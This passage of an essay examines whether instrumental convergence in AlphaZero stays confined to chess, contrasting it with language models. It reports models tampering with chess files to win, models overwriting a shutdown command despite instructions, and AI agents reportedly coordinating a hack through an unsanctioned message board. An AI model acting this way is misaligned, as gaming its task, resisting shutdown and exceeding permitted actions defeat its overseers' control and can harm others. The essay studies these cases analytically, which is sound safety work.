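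Language models have also acted far outside their intended limits in settings other than games. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack of the company Hugging Face over several days.

### Differences besides the actions

AlphaZero acted only on the board, while o1-preview also acted beyond it. The two systems differ in several ways besides the range of actions available to them, so comparing them does not show that the wider range caused the difference in behavior.

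| | AlphaZero | Evolved tic-tac-toe network | Palisade's language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Results of self-play | Selection of successful networks | Human text, then further training |
| Knowledge of computers | None | None | Extensive |
| Instructions in words | None | None | Win against a powerful engine |
| Available actions | Chess moves | Squares on an unlimited board | Chess moves and computer commands |

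Training alone can change how often a model uses unintended shortcuts. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) compared four pairs of language models. In each pair, the second model was the first with additional reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. They tested all the models on the same eight tasks, such as recording sales when there were too few valid ones to meet a quota.

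The additional training raised the rate of unintended shortcuts by 32% to 170%. These are relative increases, so a rise from 10% to 27% would count as 170%. For the pair that produced R1, one of the models in Palisade's study, the increase was 56%. The average increase across the pairs was larger in coding tasks (301%) than in the others (43%), perhaps because the training included many coding problems.

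Some of the increase may come from greater ability rather than a greater inclination to take shortcuts. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that the earlier models sometimes made too little progress on a complicated task to reach the shortcut. Training also does not affect every model the same way, since o1 and o3-mini are reasoning models too and did not interfere in Palisade's chess games.

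Knowledge probably matters even more in the comparison with AlphaZero. Suppose that interfering with a game takes five commands in the right order, with 100 possible commands at each step. A program choosing at random would find the sequence about once in 100⁵, or ten billion, attempts. A language model has read a great deal about files and software and may find it on the first attempt. If AlphaZero had the same commands and did not interfere, that might be because it had never found the sequence.

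### What a controlled test would involve

To test how actions beyond the board affect a program like AlphaZero, researchers would have to train several versions from random weights with the same network, objective and amount of computation, changing only the available actions. Some versions could, for example, be able to request more computing power, one of the resources in Omohundro's original argument.

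| Version | Extra action, available once per game | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Moves only | None | None |
| Useful action | Give up a turn | Doubles the player's simulations for the rest of the game |
| Placebo | Give up a turn | None |

The placebo is necessary because giving up a turn can itself be useful in chess, as in mutual zugzwang. If the second version used its action much more often than the third, the additional search would probably be the reason.

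The network's input would have to include both players' simulation budgets. Otherwise, the value head would give a position the same value at 800 simulations per move as at 1,600. The rules used inside the search would also have to include the new action.

The program could then learn the value of computing power as it learns the value of a pawn. In the Hex experiments by Anthony and colleagues, doubling the simulations gave a win rate of 56%, or an average result of 0.56 − 0.44 = 0.12. If the benefit in chess were similar and giving up a turn lowered the expected result by 0.05, the action would improve the result by 0.07 overall. If giving up a turn lowered it by 0.20, the program should keep playing chess moves. Researchers could vary this loss and the number of extra simulations to see whether the program's choices changed accordingly. The program should also stop choosing the action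 once a game is clearly won.

Such a test would show whether the program uses a resource its designers have made available. A harder version would leave the resource unlabelled, so the program had to discover it through a sequence of other actions. The longer the sequence, the more a failure to find the resource would reflect poor exploration.

Language models need a different comparison, because a model that can only submit legal moves cannot interfere with the game. Researchers could give copies of the same model identical instructions and identical-looking files, but let changes to the files affect the game for only half of the copies. At first, both groups should try to change the files equally often, and that rate would measure the model's initial tendency to interfere. Training the copies further on the results of their games would then show whether the tendency grows when interference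 works and fades when it does not. Repeating the experiment with the rules of chess stated explicitly would help distinguish misunderstanding the task from being willing to break its rules.

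## Whether a closed set of moves removes the drive for resources or only confines it

AlphaZero plays as if pieces, mobility and a safe king were worth having, yet it has never acted to obtain anything beyond the board. Few people dispute either fact, but people draw different conclusions from them. Some think AlphaZero has the drives that Omohundro predicted for a chess robot, but only inside the game. Others think a chess program has no such drives, or no goals of any kind.

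### The drives and their counterparts in chess

Omohundro uses "drive" to mean a tendency that a sufficiently advanced AI system will have unless its designers explicitly counteract it. Most of the drives in this table come from his 2008 paper. Freedom of action is closer to what Turner and colleagues call power, the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals.

| Drive | Nearest counterpart in chess | Where the comparison fails |
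|---|---|---|
| Acquire resources | Material and space | A captured piece leaves the board instead of joining the captor's side |
| Use resources efficiently | Bringing idle pieces into play | Fairly close |
| Protect oneself | King safety | Checkmate ends the game but does not harm the program |
| Keep one's freedom of action | Mobility | The opponent's mobility matters as well |
| Improve oneself | None | Training improves the network, but no move affects how |
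| Copy oneself | None | Promoting a pawn adds a queen, not another player |
| Protect one's goals from change | None | The rules fix what counts as a win |
| Resist shutdown | None | No move affects the computer's power |

The concept of a resource fits shogi, or Japanese chess, better than it fits chess. Silver and colleagues explain that a captured piece in shogi changes sides, and its new owner can later drop it back on the board. Taking a rook therefore both weakens the opponent and strengthens the player who took it.

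Avoiding checkmate is part of AlphaZero's terminal objective, because checkmate is a loss by definition, but keeping three pawns in front of the king on move 15 is a means to that end, because it makes checkmate on move 30 less likely. The king is more like a possession the program must keep than like the program itself, because a lost game leaves the network intact and gives it more data to learn from.

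The drives with no counterpart in chess all concern the system itself, which people or the system could improve, copy, alter or switch off. AlphaZero's input describes the pieces and includes nothing about the program itself. Chess can therefore test Omohundro's claims about resources but not his claims about literal self-preservation.

### Whether the comparison explains anything

Calling a knight a resource adds nothing to what chess players already know about knights, so the comparison is useful only if the general theory of instrumental subgoals predicts something about play.

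According to *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024), someone who barely knows chess cannot foresee a grandmaster's moves but can expect the grandmaster to win, to work towards an advantage in pieces or position, and to open by advancing the king's or queen's pawn. The paper classes all three as convergent behaviours.

Only the prediction about pieces and position resembles instrumental convergence, which requires behaviour to be useful for many different objectives and not merely predictable. Expecting the grandmaster to win is a judgement about skill. The prediction about the opening depends on knowing how people play chess, and would be useless in another game.

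Someone who had never seen a board game could guess from the general theory that having more pieces and more available moves is good. That guess would have been reasonable for the Ludii games but no help in Hex, where nothing in the theory suggests forming a bridge. So the theory has some predictive value, but much less than knowledge of the game.

Turner and colleagues give a clearer example of convergence, in which two objectives in the same environment favour the same subgoal. In Atari games, avoiding death helps an agent that aims to complete the game, and it also helps an agent rewarded only for curiosity, presumably because dying sends the curious agent back to a part of the game it has already seen. To find out whether the same holds in chess, researchers could keep the rules the same and train separate programs to win, to promote a pawn first or to survive as long as possible. Material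 would count as convergent if all of them came to value it.

In an online discussion of chess programs, Gram Stone suggested another version that needs only one terminal objective. If a subplan is useful in many other plans, a program that chooses moves for their consequences should carry it out often. An extra rook, for example, helps attack a king, escort a pawn and defend a bad endgame. This might explain why AlphaZero has a general preference for material instead of a separate habit for every type of position. A network of limited size cannot memorise every position, so a feature that helps in many of them is worth representing.

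### Two claims about AlphaZero

The confinement claim is that instrumental convergence appears inside the game, as a drive for the game's own resources. The evidence is good for material and weaker for king safety and space.

The transfer claim, which is stronger, is that the same system would seek resources and self-protection outside the game if its actions allowed it. But "the same system" could mean either the trained network or the training procedure that produced it.

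The trained network carries little from one game to another. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. Even its preferences about board games are therefore limited to one game. The procedure did carry over. Silver and colleagues used the same settings to train a separate instance for each of chess, shogi and Go, except that they adjusted the random noise in the search to the typical number of legal moves.

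Suppose engineers added a 4,673rd output to the chess network's policy head, labelled "request more memory", and did no further training. The probability of this output would depend on the arbitrary starting values of its new weights, so a high probability would not be evidence of a drive for memory. The transfer claim has almost no support as a claim about the trained chess network. It is more plausible as a claim about what training would produce if outside actions were available from the start.

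### Goals defined within a search space

In its 2018 reply to Omohundro, Responsible Intelligent Systems, a research project at Utrecht, first denies that present AI systems seek goals. It argues that people write the algorithm and define the space it searches, so the goals are theirs, whether the algorithm uses hand-written rules, neural networks or evolution. The project then sets this point aside and grants that designers can find it useful to talk about a program's goals.

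Its main argument would apply even to a program with goals. The designers define a chess program's goal relative to the space of chess moves, so the goal has no meaning outside that space. On this view, it is "impossible by definition" for the program to leave the space, however much computing power it has.

This is right about AlphaZero's search. More computing power lets it examine more chess positions, but it examines only chess positions, so it cannot produce a plan for guarding a power cable.

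A difference in objectives also supports the argument. The utility of Omohundro's robot depends on how many games it wins, but AlphaZero's training objective does not depend on the number of games. Winning 90 games out of 100 gives the same average result as winning 900 out of 1,000, so playing more games would not improve that average even if the network represented its off switch.

But the argument rests on the false assumption that a program whose actions are all moves in the game can affect only the game. The evolved tic-tac-toe network played only legal squares, yet its moves made its opponents run out of memory.

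Responsible Intelligent Systems also anticipates the reply that designers could widen the search space, and calls it begging the question. In its example, someone teaches chess to a military drone that can identify and kill combatants, and nobody should be surprised when the drone kills its opponent. Omohundro was describing a robot, which has no fixed list of chess moves, and the Utrecht post agrees that a machine with enough other actions could use the tactics he describes. The two sides therefore have little to dispute about actual cases, but they still disagree about whether future systems will resemble the chess program or the drone. The post doubts that a completely general search space makes sense, because it would have to be infinite in so many respects.

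### Convergence that "stays contained"

A discussion under *o1 is a bad idea*, a 2024 post about OpenAI's o1, includes the confinement claim in almost the same words. The post argues that training language models by reinforcement learning brings them closer to a situation where designers must specify values exactly right to avoid catastrophe.

Part of the discussion was about how often a system receives feedback. Training on human ratings gives frequent feedback, and one participant thought it produced almost no instrumental convergence. Chess gives feedback only at the end of the game and, in the same participant's view, produces plenty. The reasoning is easy to follow in AlphaZero's case. If DeepMind had rewarded it for every capture, material would have been part of its terminal objective. As it was, the program had to find its own means. (AlphaZero's feedback is not entirely of this kind,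 because the search also gives the policy head a target at every position.)

Another participant replied that programs had long been superhuman at chess without showing strong convergence. This participant expected AI systems to want some resources, because resources help with many goals, but thought the systems' goals would stay local and close to the training task. The answer was that chess is a bounded universe in which "all the instrumental convergence stays contained", whereas language models have far more contact with the real world. The skeptical participant accepted that chess was an extreme case.

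Both expected a chess program to stay within chess. They disagreed about how much instrumental convergence to expect from systems trained on more realistic tasks, so AlphaZero's behaviour cannot settle the question.

Stone attributes the containment to what a program can represent. He says a chess program uses "an ontology of chess" and an unsafe program "an ontology of nature", where an ontology is the set of things in a system's model of the world. Someone objected with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of a machine that turns the Earth into computing hardware to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers. The machine's goal is purely mathematical, but that does not confine its actions to mathematics.

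The objection shows that a narrow goal is not enough to remove the drive for resources, but it doesn't refute Stone. Bostrom's machine must know a great deal about matter and computers to carry out its plan, and AlphaZero has no information about either. The language models in Palisade's study had the same narrow aim of winning a chess game, and some of them used their knowledge of computer files to pursue it.

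### Many goals that fit the same moves

*Chess bots do not have goals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a chess program isn't trying to win. It doesn't look for more games to win, bait weak opponents into mistakes or object when an opponent breaks the rules. It also receives no reward for winning after training.

Parts of the post's argument are unconvincing. A trained network keeps the preferences it acquired in training, even if the rewards stop. AlphaZero's input includes the seven previous positions, so the post is also not quite right that the program cannot tell that successive boards come from the same game.

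A better argument in the post is that chess moves cannot show what a program would do elsewhere. Imagine one program that aims to win by any means, another that aims to win only by legal moves, and a third that would also sacrifice any number of games to keep its computer running. If they can only make legal moves, all three will choose the same ones. Training on chess games then gives them the same rewards, so it cannot favour one aim over another.

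This is a reason not to infer from AlphaZero's strong play that it would try to win by other means, but it doesn't show that AlphaZero has one of the harmless aims. Its network cannot represent a computer, so there may be no correct answer about which kind of aim it has.

According to the post, any part of a chess network devoted to the real world would also be wasted. AlphaZero's loss function gives this some support because it penalizes large weights, so weights that did not improve the network's predictions would only increase the loss.

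Some of the dispute is about the word "goal". The post defines a system as having a goal if a simple description predicts its behaviour. "Trying to win" predicts AlphaZero's choices among legal moves very well, but it does not predict that the program will ignore the many other things that would help it win. By this definition, whether AlphaZero has a goal depends on whether one considers only the moves available to it.

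### The size of the action space

The post *Chess bots do not have goals* criticises *The Problem*, an essay by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. The post suggests that many people in the field may believe enough optimisation would make even a chess program dangerous. A MIRI employee who had worked on the essay replied that they had never heard anyone express that belief. In the employee's view, chess systems are safe because their action space is very small, "not because they aren't pursuing goals".

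A small action space makes safety easy to check, because a person can list every possible output in advance and ask whether any of them could kill people. AlphaZero's encoding contains 4,672 moves, which someone could check in about eight hours at six seconds each. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments can produce about 10⁴⁷⁰ different messages of 100 fragments, too many for anyone to read.

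Checking the outputs works for chess because the effect of every move on the position is known, and because the software around the game does nothing unexpected with the move. So the number of outputs isn't quite the right measure. A controller with only two might be able to open a dam, and checking them would reveal the danger only to someone who knew what the dam does. In the tic-tac-toe case, someone who checked the coordinates of a distant square would have found nothing wrong unless they knew how the opposing programs stored the board.

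The post's author later argued that the narrowness of the training environment matters more than the number of possible outputs. A language model trained to play chess could still write anything, but it might become very good at chess without acquiring any drive to win in other settings.

The two explanations disagree about some systems that are narrow in one respect and broad in another. By the employee's criterion, a language model that knows a lot about computers but can output only legal chess moves is safe, whatever its goals. By the author's criterion, a network trained only on chess should be safe even if it can send commands to a computer, because nothing in its training rewarded sending them.

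The experiments with language models do not show which of these explanations is right. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI scheming with earlier attempts to teach language to apes, notes that the models altered the chessboard especially when told that they could not win by normal play. Those models aimed to win because they were instructed to, so their behaviour is not evidence about what training on chess would do.

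The same paper describes an experiment in which researchers gave language models a series of maths problems and asked them partway through to shut themselves down. The models sometimes overwrote the shutdown command, even when explicitly told not to. A chess program could not do this whatever its aims, because no chess move changes a command.

### When training could produce an outside strategy

A program that learns by trial and error can learn a strategy that involves affecting things outside its game only if one of its available actions has such an effect, the effect improves the training signal, and the training procedure can credit the improvement to that action.

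The tic-tac-toe network met all three conditions. It could output a move on a distant square, the resulting crash counted as a win, and evolution kept the networks that won. Evolution selects whole networks, so it can reinforce a habit without any record of which move caused the win.

For AlphaZero, the answers depend on the strategy.

| Possible strategy | Can AlphaZero cause it? | Does it improve the training signal? | Can training credit it? |
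|---|---|---|---|
| Activating a rook | Yes | Yes, when it leads to better results | Yes |
| Freeing memory for a larger search | Perhaps | No, with a fixed 800 simulations per move | No |
| Preventing someone from switching off the computer | No | No, because an unfinished game has no result | No |
| Avoiding resignation in a lost game | Yes, through the value head | No | No |
| Prolonging a lost game up to the length limit | Sometimes | Yes, if the game then counts as a draw | Yes |

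Resignation is the closest thing to an off switch in AlphaZero's training. In the version that McGrath and colleagues trained, AlphaZero played 20% of its self-play games to the end. In the other 80%, it resigned when the value head gave an expected score of 5% or less (*v* ≤ −0.9 on a scale where a loss is −1 and a win is 1). The network's output therefore partly determines whether a game continues, and if the value head never went below −0.8, AlphaZero would never resign.

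Training does not favour a value head that prolongs games by overrating losing positions. Suppose the player loses 92% of games from a position and draws the other 8%, for an average result of −0.92, but the network rates the position at −0.80, too high for the program to resign. The games are played to the end, so their recorded results average −0.92, and training lowers the estimate towards that figure. The loss function contains no reward for longer games. Training also treats finished games as fixed data, so it cannot reward an optimistic estimate for having kept a game going.

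AlphaZero starts to resign once its estimate falls below −0.9. If 80% of games from a position are resigned and counted as losses, and the 20% played to the end average −0.92, the average recorded result is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−0.92) = −0.984. The network will then learn to rate the position as slightly worse than it is. The games played to the end limit this error but do not remove it. The rule therefore makes AlphaZero resign slightly too readily, which is the opposite of what a drive for self-preservation would do.

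The length limit could also teach AlphaZero to prolong lost games. McGrath and colleagues stopped games after 512 plies, or 256 moves by each player. If such a game counts as a draw, a losing player can gain a full point by reaching the limit. Ordinary legal moves can sometimes achieve this, the better result enters the training data, and the network's input includes the move count, so AlphaZero could learn this strategy even though it has no use in real chess. It would probably be rare, because a player can rarely hold out that long in a lost position and AlphaZero would resign most such games first. But the example shows that a program can exploit its training setup without any action outside the game.

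By contrast, prolonging a won game does not affect the training signal. Lovering and colleagues connect AlphaZero's delays in Hex with a move that commentators called "slack", which its predecessor AlphaGo played at move 167 of a 211-move game.

AlphaZero's training procedure would reinforce the use of any resource that met the conditions, whether a rook or a larger search budget. If no outside resource meets them, the network never acquires a preference for one. The word "confined" is therefore somewhat misleading, since nothing found in the network suggests that it already has a preference for computing power that the list of moves holds back.

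This applies only to strategies a system discovers through training. Omohundro's robot works out its strategy by reasoning, and a language model can draw on what it has read. Such systems need an available action and some understanding of what it would achieve, but they need not have been rewarded for it before. AlphaZero's failure to meet the conditions is therefore no reassurance about them, though a fixed set of actions like MuZero's would still limit what they could do.

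### Hard problems with complete rules

Both sides of the debate use chess programs to show what is possible. The MIRI employee uses them to answer people who say that AI will never beat humans at a cognitive task, or never pursue one aim over many steps. But AlphaZero also shows that a program can far exceed human ability at a hard problem without seeking anything outside it.

*Chess bots do not have goals* expresses the hope that the same will be true of theorem provers, programs that search for mathematical proofs, and that these could help researchers make more general systems safe. The employee guessed that the vast majority of theorem provers are basically safe even under strong optimisation, but thought much would depend on the details.

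Formal proofs resemble chess in that the rules define every permitted step and a program checks the result. If a fault made the checker accept a certain kind of invalid proof, the prover could write one, and training would reinforce the habit because acceptance would count as success. The harm would probably be limited to a false theorem. To rely on complete rules, one has to be sure that the software enforces them as written.

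AlphaZero depends on complete rules for its training as well as its safety. Its 44 million training games, at roughly 80 plies each and 800 simulations per move, involve close to three trillion simulations. The rules determine the consequences of each simulated move with almost no computation and no risk. They also determine who won each game, so nobody has to judge. A program that learned to treat patients could not try trillions of treatments on them, and doctors might disagree about which outcome was best.

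The main difference between a game and most real tasks is that a game's rules are complete, not that it has fewer variables. The MIRI employee suggests that if AI can master a game with *n* variables, it could in principle master one with 100*n* or even 10⁸⁰, but this addresses only the number of variables. Go has a much larger board than chess, and its rules are just as complete. *Computation Chess and Language in Artificial Intelligence* contrasts chess with natural language, which it describes as having open-ended rules and diffuse objectives and as inseparable from bodily experience. Nobody can list all the permitted sentences and their effects on readers.

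Even "win a chess game against a grandmaster" can be either a problem within chess, solved by a sequence of moves, or a task in the world. The task in the world includes arranging the game, turning up for it and perhaps paying for lessons, and no list covers all the ways to influence the result. A designer who wants the safety of the chess problem has to limit the system to choosing moves and leave everything else to people.

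Many practical problems fall between the two. Engineers could write rules for placing the components of a computer chip, score each layout by the length of its wires, and train a program like AlphaZero to find good ones. The program would have no reason to seek money or more computers. But if the rules left out heat, it might pack the busiest components together to shorten the wires, and the chip would overheat once built.
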